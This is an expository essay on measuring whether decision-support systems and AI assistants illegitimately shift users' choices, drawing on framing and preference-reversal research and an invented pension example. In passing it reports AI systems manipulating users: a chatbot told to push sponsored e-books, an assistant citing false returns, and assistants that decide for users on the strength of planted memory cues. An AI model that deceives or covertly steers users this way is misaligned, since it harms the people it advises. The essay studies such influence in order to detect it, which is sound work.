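# Testing whether decision-support systems illegitimately shift choices when preferences are unstable

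## What has to be measured, and why it is hard

A decision-support system is any tool that informs, ranks, recommends or discusses options while leaving the final choice to the user. Examples include recommenders in online shops, booklets that help patients choose between treatments, and AI assistants that talk through a choice in ordinary language. All of them change what people choose, and that is mostly their purpose. It is hard to say when a change wrongs the user, and hardest when the user had no firm preference to begin with.

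In an invented example, employees must put their retirement savings into one of two funds. The pension company that supplies their employer's AI assistant runs one, the house fund, and an outside firm runs the other. When employees choose alone, 40% pick the house fund. After they discuss the choice with the assistant, 55% do. Did the assistant shift their choices illegitimately?

At least four explanations fit. The employees may have learned something, for instance that the house fund charges lower fees than they had assumed. The presentation may have influenced them, since the house fund was at the top of the assistant's list and some people take the top item. Their answers may have been unstable, so that many of them would have picked differently on another day even without the assistant. Or the assistant may have deceived them by citing a past return that the house fund never earned.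 Most people would welcome the learning, object to the deception and disagree about the other two. Different explanations may also apply to different employees. A rise of 15 in 100 might mean that 15 people switched to the house fund, or that 25 switched to it after a misleading sentence while 10 left it after an accurate one.

### Cause and legitimacy

Anyone who tests the assistant has to determine whether it caused a shift in choices and whether that shift was illegitimate. An experiment can answer the first question without answering the second.

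To settle the causal question, researchers give the assistant to some employees, chosen at random, and put the others in a baseline, which is the condition without the influence under test. The induced shift is the difference in choices (or in stated preferences) that the system causes relative to that baseline:

induced shift = 55% with the assistant − 40% in the baseline = 15 percentage points

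Since chance alone decides who gets the assistant, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including how much people's answers vary on their own. With enough people, random assignment therefore rules out the possibility that employees merely changed their minds without the assistant's influence. Learning, wording and deception remain possible explanations, because the assistant could cause the shift through any of them.

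A real experiment comes close to this case. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a small bonus that depended on simulated results. The employees then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise. One portfolio was aggressive (A) and the other conservative (C). To measure how far the advice carried, the researchers treated every portfolio as a list of eleven percentages and located each employee's final portfolio P on the line between the two recommendations:

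position of P = (A − C) · (P − C) / ‖A − C‖²

The conservative recommendation scores 0 on this scale and the aggressive one scores 1. The portfolios of employees who saw the aggressive advice scored 0.368 higher than those of employees who saw the conservative advice (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433). The difference between the two groups' portfolios was therefore about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Every group received advice, so this figure measures the effect of seeing one recommendation rather than the other, not the effect of having an adviser at all.

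The causal finding is solid, but we can learn very little from it about legitimacy. The two models that gave the advice, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, used the same product table that the employees saw, so neither recommendation added a fact about the products. Employees may still have learned from seeing a worked example of how to trade return against risk. A short written rationale made no detectable difference to how much the advice shifted choices. Choi and colleagues also detected no difference between the groups in the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return for the risk taken. Random assignment led some employees to take more risk and others less, and whether a particular employee should take more risk depends at least partly on what she wants.

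The size of a shift also depends on the baseline. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When researchers instructed a chatbot to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants picked one. The share was 22.4% with an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles high, and 26.8% with a chatbot that only placed them first. The shift is therefore 38.8 points against the search page, which measures the effect of replacing search with a chatbot that pushes sponsored titles, and 34.4 points against the other chatbot, which isolates the effect of the pushing.

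A baseline may not be neutral. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), participants split money between a steady fund and a risky one. The AI adviser argued for one fund, but the baseline group read cards that also favoured one fund. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself. The adviser influenced participants more than the cards did. The researchers suggest learning as a possible reason, since the conversation may have let participants engage more deeply with the technical details.

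Users' reports can miss an assistant's influence on them, so simply asking them is not enough, though it would be easier. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, found changes in what participants did but detected no matching change in how they rated the AI, except that one group reported feeling more influenced.

Legitimacy needs something else, namely a standard. Illegitimate influence, in the sense used from here on, is influence that a stated standard rules out, and a tester who never states one has only measured a difference. Everyday vocabulary offers a start:

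- Persuasion, in its rational form, gives people reasons, as when the assistant sets out the fees of both funds.
- Nudging changes how the options appear, without force or threats and with the aim of better choices, as when the form arrives with one fund already ticked.
- Deception induces a false belief, such as belief in a return that the fund never earned.
- Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who picks the outside fund.
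- Manipulation works by getting around or impairing a person's reasoning, as when the assistant plays on the fear of a poor old age until the employee stops comparing; theorists disagree on whether it must also be hidden, intended or harmful.

Most of these follow Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), who warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the categories overlap. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion in the broad sense. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter on the philosophy of manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. Even an agreed definition would not settle when manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates identifying manipulation from explaining when and why it is wrong, and some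 philosophers hold that a nudge can be both manipulative and justified.

The ban that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 for Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, quoted by Gabriel and colleagues, combines a causal condition with standards. It covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to "a decision that that person would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is likely. The clause about the decision is causal, so random assignment can help test it. The wording on technique and the wording on harm set two different standards.

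### What the employee wanted before

The obvious standard is what the employee wanted beforehand. If she preferred the outside fund, then talked to the assistant and bought the house fund, the assistant moved her away from her preference. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes this comparison part of the concept of manipulation, which gets a person to do something she was "not initially inclined to do".

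A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The reference preference is the user's own preference, which a tester compares with her choice to decide whether the system shifted that choice. It is easily confused with a baseline, which is an experimental condition with other people in it. A tester may know that employees in the baseline choose the outside fund 60% of the time and still not know which fund a particular employee preferred, or whether she preferred either.

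An employee choosing between the house fund and an outside fund may not have had a preference between them before she used the assistant. Economists commonly assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person finds one at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often lack complete preferences. A gap may have exactly one resolution, which the person would reach through investigation or thought. It may have several, or it may have none because she cannot weigh the options' advantages on a common scale. If the employee's gap has one resolution, a tester can at least ask whether the assistant helped her find it. If it has several, either fund might complete her earlier preferences equally well, and the tester then cannot judge the assistant's influence by comparing her choice with those preferences.

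Asking an employee in advance what she wants is not a reliable way to measure her preference, because the question may produce the answer. An employee with no view will usually still tick a box, and her choice may depend on the frame, meaning a feature of the presentation, such as order or default, that the tester assumes is irrelevant to what she wants. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. A surgeon who gives both still has to give one first. Similarly, every version of a questionnaire about pension funds has a frame, and an answer that an employee constructs while reading it is a poor measure of what she wanted beforehand.

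The Korean experiment had a "before" of this sort. Employees built their first portfolio from a table of eleven products, and 81% revised it after seeing one recommendation. The first portfolio may not have been what they wanted, since some of it looks like error. Asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had beaten the recommendation on both return and risk, but the researchers calculated that this was true for about 3%.

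Inferring preferences from behaviour instead of asking about them raises a different problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out both what a person prefers and how rational she is from observed behaviour alone, without assumptions about how people ought to choose. An employee who buys the expensive fund may value something about it or may have skipped the page on fees, and the purchase looks the same either way. Franklin and colleagues add that behaviour often comes first and creates the preference. In that case, a long record of past purchases may show only which options earlier screens made easy to choose.

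In the worst case, the system itself produced the earlier preference. Once someone has used the assistant for a year, it is too late to measure what they preferred before it could influence them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated choices may reflect a prior preference, earlier exposure or both, and extends this to chat, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. There is some evidence that an assistant's effects can outlast the task. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites earlier work in which opinionated writing assistants shifted the views in users' texts and then the users' own attitudes.

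Assistants that keep a memory of the user can mislead testers in another way. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) put cues about the user into an assistant's memory and posed 20 choice scenarios. With neutral memory, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. Such answers were most common when the planted cue was a preference, and the user could not see why the assistant had decided for her. A tester who took the stored entry as the reference preference would conclude that the assistant had served the user faithfully.

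Even if the employee had formed a firm preference long before anyone asked and without the assistant's help, it would still be a poor baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. A rule against any departure from the baseline would also prohibit all successful teaching.

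One option is to permit change but limit its size. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on the total shift a system may induce over a period and another on any single step. This seems a sensible precaution, but measuring the shift requires a baseline, and by the paper's own account the appropriate baseline varies with culture and a person's stage of development.

### Five standards

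People trying to improve on the standard of "what the user wanted before" have proposed broadly five alternatives. Here is how each applies to the pension case.

1. A preference that survives changes of presentation: the assistant must not move an employee away from the fund that she would choose however anyone ordered, worded or preselected the options.
2. The user's path without the system: the assistant must not take her preferences somewhere they would not have gone in its absence.
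3. The manner of influence: the assistant may move her by giving reasons and accurate information, and may not do so by getting around her reasoning, whichever fund she ends up with.
4. The user's own verdict: the influence is legitimate if she endorses it, or would endorse it, once she understands how it worked.
5. The quality of the decision: the assistant must leave her with a choice at least as well informed, as well suited to her aims and as good in its results as the one she would otherwise have made.

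The choice among them matters even when everybody accepts the same data. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares simulated advice from language models with what survey respondents already do and with the best plan in an economic model of lifetime saving. Advice can move people away from their current habits and towards that plan at the same time. In the pension case, one true sentence about fees may lead an employee to choose a cheaper fund than she would have chosen alone, and to be glad she did.

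## Evidence that preferences are formed when people are asked

For more than fifty years, psychologists have run experiments suggesting that asking people for a preference can create it. In most of them, researchers present people with essentially the same choice in two ways and check whether the answers agree. The answers often differ, and the differences follow a pattern.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

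A safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. On the standard economic view, someone who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money to give it up than to give up the long shot, since her choice and her prices both express how much she values each bet.

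Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this on 173 students. The students first chose between the two bets in each of several pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Nobody actually played. These are the answers for six of the pairs, as shares of the total:

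| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students priced the long shot higher in 83% of cases (42.5 out of 51) after choosing the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of cases after choosing the long shot. Researchers call this mismatch between choice and price a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose the safe bet.

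The students seem to have cared which bet they got, even when their prices later contradicted their choices. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Choices of the safe bet that their prices later contradicted had an average rating of 3.10, about the same as the 3.06 for those that their prices confirmed.

Carelessness is a better candidate, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with a small model. Suppose that students always have one true preference, which favours the safe bet in a share p of cases. Suppose also that they sometimes report the opposite by mistake, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the four cells of the table a, b, c and d, reading along the rows. Then, whatever the two error rates are:

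p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, when p is one half. The first experiment gives 0.295, and the other two also give values above 0.25, so no value of p fits. Even when p is one half, which gives the closest fit, the model predicts that reversals in the two directions will be equally common, but here they were 42.5% and 3.1%. Random slips may explain some reversals, but not all of them.

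Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use a different method for each task. A person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but supported this account. The possible losses affected choices but not prices, while the relative size of the winnings affected prices but not choices. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss, and 34% of the time when it had the smaller one.

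The conditions of the third experiment favored consistent answers. Fourteen students received long individual instructions, played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money and answered everything three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows this pattern in one student. In all three rounds, he chose a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the bet he chose at 400 points each time and the bet he rejected higher, at 500, then 650, then 550.

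Someone who acted on such answers could be exploited. An experimenter could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet that he likes better, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the cycle of trades. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The nine revised answers may not show what those students wanted all along, because the interviewer was pushing harder and harder for a change.

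In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, not only among students. Economists were still suspicious, and Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Reversals persisted despite their changes of method (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott also observed that money made reversals stronger, but this finding is contested because it depends on how reversals are measured.

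Practice seems to reduce preference reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied incentives, repetition, feedback and market settings, and according to Collins and James they succeeded in making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as random error would produce. Through practice, people may have discovered what they had wanted from the start, or settled on something they had not wanted before.

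### Lives saved and lives lost

Pricing and choosing are different tasks, but in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) kept the task the same and changed only the words. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme.

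If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. Nobody can tell from these data which students, because each group saw only one version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further unit matters less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point. The first version encourages readers to start from 600 deaths. Saving 200 lives then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so they prefer the certain rescue to the gamble. The second version encourages them to start from no deaths. 400 deaths then feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so they prefer the gamble to the certain deaths.

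This explanation is probably incomplete. The effect can disappear when the description of the gamble leaves out the outcome in which nobody is saved (or, in the other version, nobody dies). In prospect theory those outcomes have a value of zero, so leaving them out should make no difference.

The finding has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a joint project from 2014, research teams tested the same thirteen psychological effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants, and the disease problem was among the ten that replicated. Across the thirteen effects, results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between samples inside and outside the United States. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, pooled 51 studies with nearly 13,500 participants and put the average effect of framing on risky choices at 0.437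 standard deviations. That is a moderate effect, so the 50-point swing in the original classroom is a poor guide to how much a change of wording usually shifts choices.

### Arbitrary starting points

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a subtler kind of instability, which they called coherent arbitrariness. They had people consider an arbitrary number as a possible price for a product and then state what they would really pay. People who had considered a high number tended to offer more, but people still ranked the products sensibly, offering more for better versions of a product.

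Later attempts to repeat the result have found weaker effects, so we should not assume that any arbitrary number will change what people are willing to pay. We also should not use the better-established evidence on anchoring in general to support the result. In the anchoring tasks that replicated in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, people estimated facts, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. Someone who doesn't know the population of Chicago has good reason to look for hints. Her estimate can also be wrong, but it is unclear what would make an offer for a bottle of wine wrong.

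Even a weak version of the effect would matter to a tester. Suppose a form asks an employee whether she would pay a fee of 2% a year for a well-managed fund, then asks for the most she would pay for each of five funds. Her five answers may be perfectly consistent, with higher fees for better funds, and still all be too high because of the 2% in the opening question. Checking her answers against one another would not reveal this, so the tester would need a second group of employees whose form opened with a different number.

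### From unstable answers to constructed preferences

Slovic argued in 1995, as John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson did in their work on decision strategies, that people often construct a preference when they have to express one. On this view, a person asked what she would pay for a bet works out an answer on the spot, whereas she would recall her date of birth however the question was worded. Her method for valuing the bet depends on the task, the layout of the information and the effort she is willing to spend. A different question prompts a different method, which affects her answer. *Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this literature, concludes that measuring a preference is already an intervention in how it forms.

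The experiments do not prove that preferences are formed when people are asked. A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the students had a stable ranking of the bets but were bad at turning it into dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of pricing, in which people adjust too little from a starting amount, explains how this mistake could happen. One of their students admitted that he had not been thinking of the odds when he set his price, which sounds much more like an oversight than a second preference.

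But this reply works only if one of the two methods gives the true ranking, and it is hard to say which. In the second experiment, choices were insensitive to the relative size of the winnings, which presumably matters to a gambler, and prices were insensitive to the losses. Another student explained that the value he put on the long shot changed when it stood alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". If he had a ranking independent of both tasks, neither task recovered it. The disease problem is even harder to reconcile with this reply, because respondents did not have to translate anything into dollars and both groups made the same kind of choice.

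The thesis allows that people have some preferences before anyone asks, and that some of these resist persuasion. Someone who has bought the same coffee for ten years can recall that preference, and reordering the menu will hardly affect it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The paper also distinguishes momentary wants from abstract values, such as security or benevolence, which last longer. An employee may have cared about security all her life and still have no preference between two funds, because she has never had to work out which provides more of it.

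Testers therefore need to know whose preferences are strong. Asking people how strongly they feel is not enough, as the ratings in the first gambling experiment show. Experience with similar decisions is probably a better sign, but people have little of it for the decisions on which they most want advice. Few people choose a pension fund or a cancer treatment often enough to get any practice.

### When a frame carries information

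Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions. This challenges the assumption behind the argument so far, that frames are irrelevant and people who respond to them are therefore making some kind of error.

If surgeons tend to mention survival when they think well of an operation and deaths when they have doubts, a patient who hears about survival learns something about her surgeon's opinion and is right to give it some weight. Similarly, an employee who finds one fund already ticked on a form may conclude that her employer recommends it, and one who sees a fund at the top of a list may suppose that somebody ranked it first for a reason. People make inferences like these in everyday conversation.

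On this reading, some framing effects are evidence of good sense. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reaches a compatible conclusion, that framing effects point to adaptive processes in human judgement rather than simply to irrationality. The disease problem also leaves room for inference, because a statement that 200 people will be saved does not explicitly mention the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them will survive too. For that reader, the two versions describe different programmes.

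It is doubtful that this reading covers everything. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In one they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain together with the risky loss. Adding up the possible outcomes gives:

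- sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
- risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

The second combination is better by $10 whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When the researchers offered the two combinations to another 86 people with the sums already done, all 86 took the better one. It is hard to see what the first group could have inferred from the layout that would justify giving up $10. They apparently didn't add the decisions together. A modified version with real payments produced a similar pattern.

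Whether such an inference is correct also depends on whether the speaker is reliable. In experiments, researchers usually assign wordings at random, so the wording reflects nobody's opinion, but participants do not know this and respond as they would to a surgeon. In an advisory system, the wording may reflect an honest opinion or the company's own interest. If a pension company lists a fund first because it earns the highest commission, an employee who takes the top place as a recommendation reasons sensibly but forms a false belief. Her choice would look the same in the data if the company had ranked the funds honestly.

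### How stable people are across tasks and over time

If people construct many of their preferences, we would expect the same person to look different from one setting to the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this unusually directly in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* by observing the same people in an experiment and in a supermarket.

They measured consistency, not the preferences themselves. Economists call a set of choices consistent if some fixed ranking of the options could have produced all of them. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of mostly meat on a day when she could have afforded her usual basket of vegetables, and on another day buys that vegetable basket although the meat basket would have cost less. No single ranking fits both purchases. A common index gives choices without such conflicts a score of 1. A score of 0.95 means roughly that the conflicts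 disappear if we ignore wasted spending of up to 5% of the budget.

Chen and colleagues began with 6,144 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. The 1,055 who agreed to take part in an experiment each made 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Each person therefore had one consistency score for investing tokens and another for buying food. The two scores were uncorrelated, and three alternative indices of consistency gave the same result.

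To find out whether the cause was the type of decision or the setting, the researchers gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks involving risk, sharing with others, and food. Consistency was moderately correlated across the three, so the setting seems to be a large part of the cause. Within the supermarket, correlations were generally low, both between categories such as fruit and snacks (822 customers) and between periods from 2018 to 2021 (938 customers). They rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about the form of preferences.

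Shoppers' choices were more random than those in the experiment, but this does not establish that shoppers are irrational. Their choices also varied with the season, the time of day, discounts and shopping experience. A method that assumes one fixed ranking will classify a person whose tastes change over two years as inconsistent, even if each purchase was exactly what she wanted that day. A loyalty card may also record a whole family's shopping.

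Judging by the research that Chen and colleagues review, people's preferences are only moderately consistent across settings. Their willingness to take risks differs between finance, health and leisure. In a result that bears directly on pensions, Einav and colleagues (2012) found that employees' attitudes to risk were positively related across five kinds of workplace insurance, but less closely related to how they invested their retirement savings. Studies have also found moderate or weak correlations across settings for patience and generosity.

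Preferences can change simply because time passes. *Constructive Alignment* describes the familiar case in which people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is close. An employee asked in January how much she wants to save from June onwards may give a different answer in June, even if no one has advised her. A comparison group asked on the same two dates controls for this drift, but it cannot settle whether her January or June answer should count as her reference preference.

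This evidence limits how far a tester can rely on measurements from other settings. An employee's choice of cautious car insurance is weak evidence that she wants a cautious pension fund, and a high consistency score on a laboratory task does not show that her choice between two funds was firm. A tester who needs to know how stable people's preferences are in a particular decision has little alternative but to measure their stability in that decision.

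### What a framing effect tells a tester

In the pension example, 40% of employees chose the house fund on their own. Suppose the tester runs this baseline twice, and 47% choose the house fund when it is at the top of the form but 33% when it is at the bottom. Moving one line on the form then shifts choices by 14 points, almost as much as the 15-point shift from the assistant. This shows that many of these employees are easily swayed and that the 40% did not measure a fixed preference. Whether some narrower group has a preference that can be recovered from such answers is a separate problem that can be partly solved.

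She has not learned whether anybody was wronged by the form or the assistant. Some employees may have read the top position as a recommendation, and perhaps it was one. Others may have had no preference between the funds, in which case they needed a tiebreaker and the order provided it. She cannot tell these cases apart from the size of the effect. In the disease problem, a change of wording changed the choices of 50 people in 100, but the expected number of deaths is the same under both programmes, so neither group chose worse on that measure. In the problem with the two money decisions, the layout led most people to choose an option that was worse in every outcome, though only by $10.

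A small effect does not show that a system's influence is legitimate either. If a false claim about past returns changes the choices of just 2 employees in 100, it has still misled those two.

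## Recovering a preference by varying the presentation

Moving a fund up or down a form changes some employees' choices but not others'. If an employee would pick the outside fund whether it came first or last, and whichever box her employer had ticked in advance, her choices are about as good evidence as choices can provide that she wants it. Under the strongest version of the first of the five standards, a choice reveals what a person wants if it stays the same under every frame, and mostly reflects the frame if it doesn't. By this standard, a system is suspect where its users' choices change with how it presents the options.

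Much of this standard's appeal is that a tester can apply it without deciding what is good for people. She doesn't need to judge whether low fees matter more than a familiar name, or whether a 25-year-old should be saving at all. But she still has to decide which features of a presentation count as frames, which is harder than it looks.

### Comparisons that never reverse

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) formalized the idea in *(A, f)*. In ordinary choice theory, a choice depends only on A, the set of options. They let it also depend on f, the frame. A form with the house fund ticked and a form with the outside fund ticked have the same A but a different f.

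Salant and Rubinstein then look for a ranking that could summarise a person's choices across many frames. In any set of options, she must choose an option under at least one frame exactly when nothing else in the set ranks above it. Suppose an employee choosing between a house fund and an outside fund picks whichever comes first. She chooses each fund under some frame, so neither can rank above the other. The outside fund could rank above the house fund only if she did not pick the house fund under any frame. Some patterns of choice fit no such ranking, and they work out the conditions under which one exists.

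Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar rule for judging welfare in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They rank one option above another only if changing the presentation never reverses the comparison. Otherwise they leave the two unranked, unless a clearly identifiable mistake, such as a false belief, lies behind a choice (Thoma 2026, *The precision fallacy*).

Suppose the employer adds a third fund, which tracks the stock market. One employee prefers the outside fund to the house fund under every frame, but her choice between the outside fund and the tracker depends on the order. On Bernheim and Rangel's rule, an assistant that moves her from the outside fund to the house fund makes her worse off by her own standards, but one that moves her from the outside fund to the tracker makes her neither worse off nor better off.

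The rule is hard to use on real data. As Goldin and Reck (2018) note in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, researchers typically see each person choose under only one frame, so they cannot tell whose choices would reverse. An employer, for example, enrols each new employee only once. Giving everyone both forms is an imperfect solution, because the form people see first may affect how they respond to the second. The rule also yields no preference for people whose choices do reverse, and they are the people a tester worries about most. Finally, each extra frame can remove a comparison from the ranking but never restore one, so a tester who tries enough frames may be left with very few comparisons.

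### Seeing each person only once

Goldin and Reck's own method avoids the first of these difficulties. It applies to a choice between two options under two frames. They illustrate it with an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Under an opt-in policy, the company needs a customer's permission. Under an opt-out policy, it may use her data unless she refuses. In their invented figures, 40% of customers consent under opt-in and 65% under opt-out.

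The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Separability: the frame does not affect which option a person prefers. If someone chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it changes what she wants.
2. Exogeneity: which frame a person sees is unrelated to what she would choose under either of them. Random assignment guarantees this.
3. Consistency: anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
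4. Monotonicity: the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction. No customer consents under opt-in but refuses under opt-out.

Economists usually assume that everyone prefers whatever they choose, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. A framing effect contradicts it, because the same customers cannot mostly prefer privacy and also mostly prefer to share. Goldin and Reck weaken the assumption only as much as needed to fit the data.

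We can recover the preferences of customers who choose against the frame. Under opt-in, doing nothing counts as refusal, so a customer must act to consent. If she does, then by monotonicity she would also consent under opt-out, where consent requires no action. She is therefore a consistent chooser who prefers to consent. By the same reasoning, a customer who refuses under opt-out is a consistent chooser who prefers to refuse.

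Because chance decides who sees which policy, each group stands in for the whole population. The 40% who consent under opt-in estimate the share of all customers who would consent either way. The 35% who refuse under opt-out estimate the share who would refuse either way. The remaining 25% go along with the default:

| | Would refuse under opt-in | Would consent under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse under opt-out | 35% | 0% (by monotonicity) |
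| Would consent under opt-out | 25% | 40% |

Write Y(0) for the share who choose an option under the frame that works against it, and Y(1) for the share who choose it under the frame that favours it. Then:

share of consistent choosers = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 75%

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

The tester still cannot classify every customer, because someone who consents under opt-out may want to share her data or may never have looked at the box. But one observation per person is enough to recover the size of each group.

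Among all customers, 40% prefer to consent, 35% prefer to refuse, and the 25% who follow the default could prefer either. The share who prefer to consent is therefore between 40% and 65%, which are the shares who consent under the two policies.

These estimates depend heavily on monotonicity. Suppose some customers always reject the default. They consent under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so they look like consistent consenters in one group and consistent refusers in the other. If they make up a share d of the population, the true share of consistent consenters is 40% − d and the true share of consistent refusers is 35% − d. Because consenters are the larger group, subtracting d from both raises their share of consistent customers, so the 53% becomes a minimum. In the extreme case, d is 35%, so there are no consistent refusers, only 5% of customers are consistent consenters, and the other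 95% choose differently under the two policies. Without monotonicity, the share of all customers who prefer to consent could therefore be anything from 5% to 100%.

A majority can choose an option under each frame even though most people prefer the alternative. If 55% chose it under one frame and 60% under the other, as few as 15% might prefer it.

### Who wanted the pension

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health-care and insurance firm, which switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in April 1998. Of the employees hired under opt-in, 49.1% enrolled, compared with 85.9% of those hired under opt-out. Given the four assumptions, 49.1% of employees would enrol under either default and 14.1% would stay out under either. These consistent choosers made up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them preferred to enrol.

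Nobody assigned employees to the two policies at random, so exogeneity depends on the earlier and later recruits being alike. They were alike on the characteristics the researchers could observe. Monotonicity is also plausible. A fall in enrolment under opt-out in any group would have refuted it, but enrolment rose in every group the researchers examined.

The estimate for all employees is much less precise. Between 49.1% and 85.9% preferred to enrol, or at least 35.0% if we drop monotonicity. To narrow the range, we need to know what the 36.8% who followed the default wanted, and we should not assume that they wanted the same as everyone else. Some people may follow defaults by temperament, whatever they prefer, but others may do so because enrolment matters little to them, and their preferences may well differ from those of people who are keen on it.

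Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. This suggests that default-followers' preferences differ from those of consistent choosers, so Goldin and Reck estimated the preferences of all employees in two ways. When they assumed that default-followers wanted the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to enrol. When they assumed instead that employees of the same kind followed the default because they had little at stake, the estimate was 69%. Both estimates are reassuringly above half, but they rest on guesses about people whose preferences nobody observed.

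Employee departures give better evidence that the method detects real preferences. The employer added 50 cents to each dollar that employees saved, up to 6% of salary, but employees had to stay two years to keep this contribution. Anyone who expected to leave sooner had a good reason not to enrol. Across groups of employees, the estimated preference for enrolling closely matched the share still at the firm after two years, which accounted for over 90% of the variation. Another possible explanation is that young and low-paid employees give too little weight to the future, so their consistent refusals could be mistakes. The pattern of departures makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

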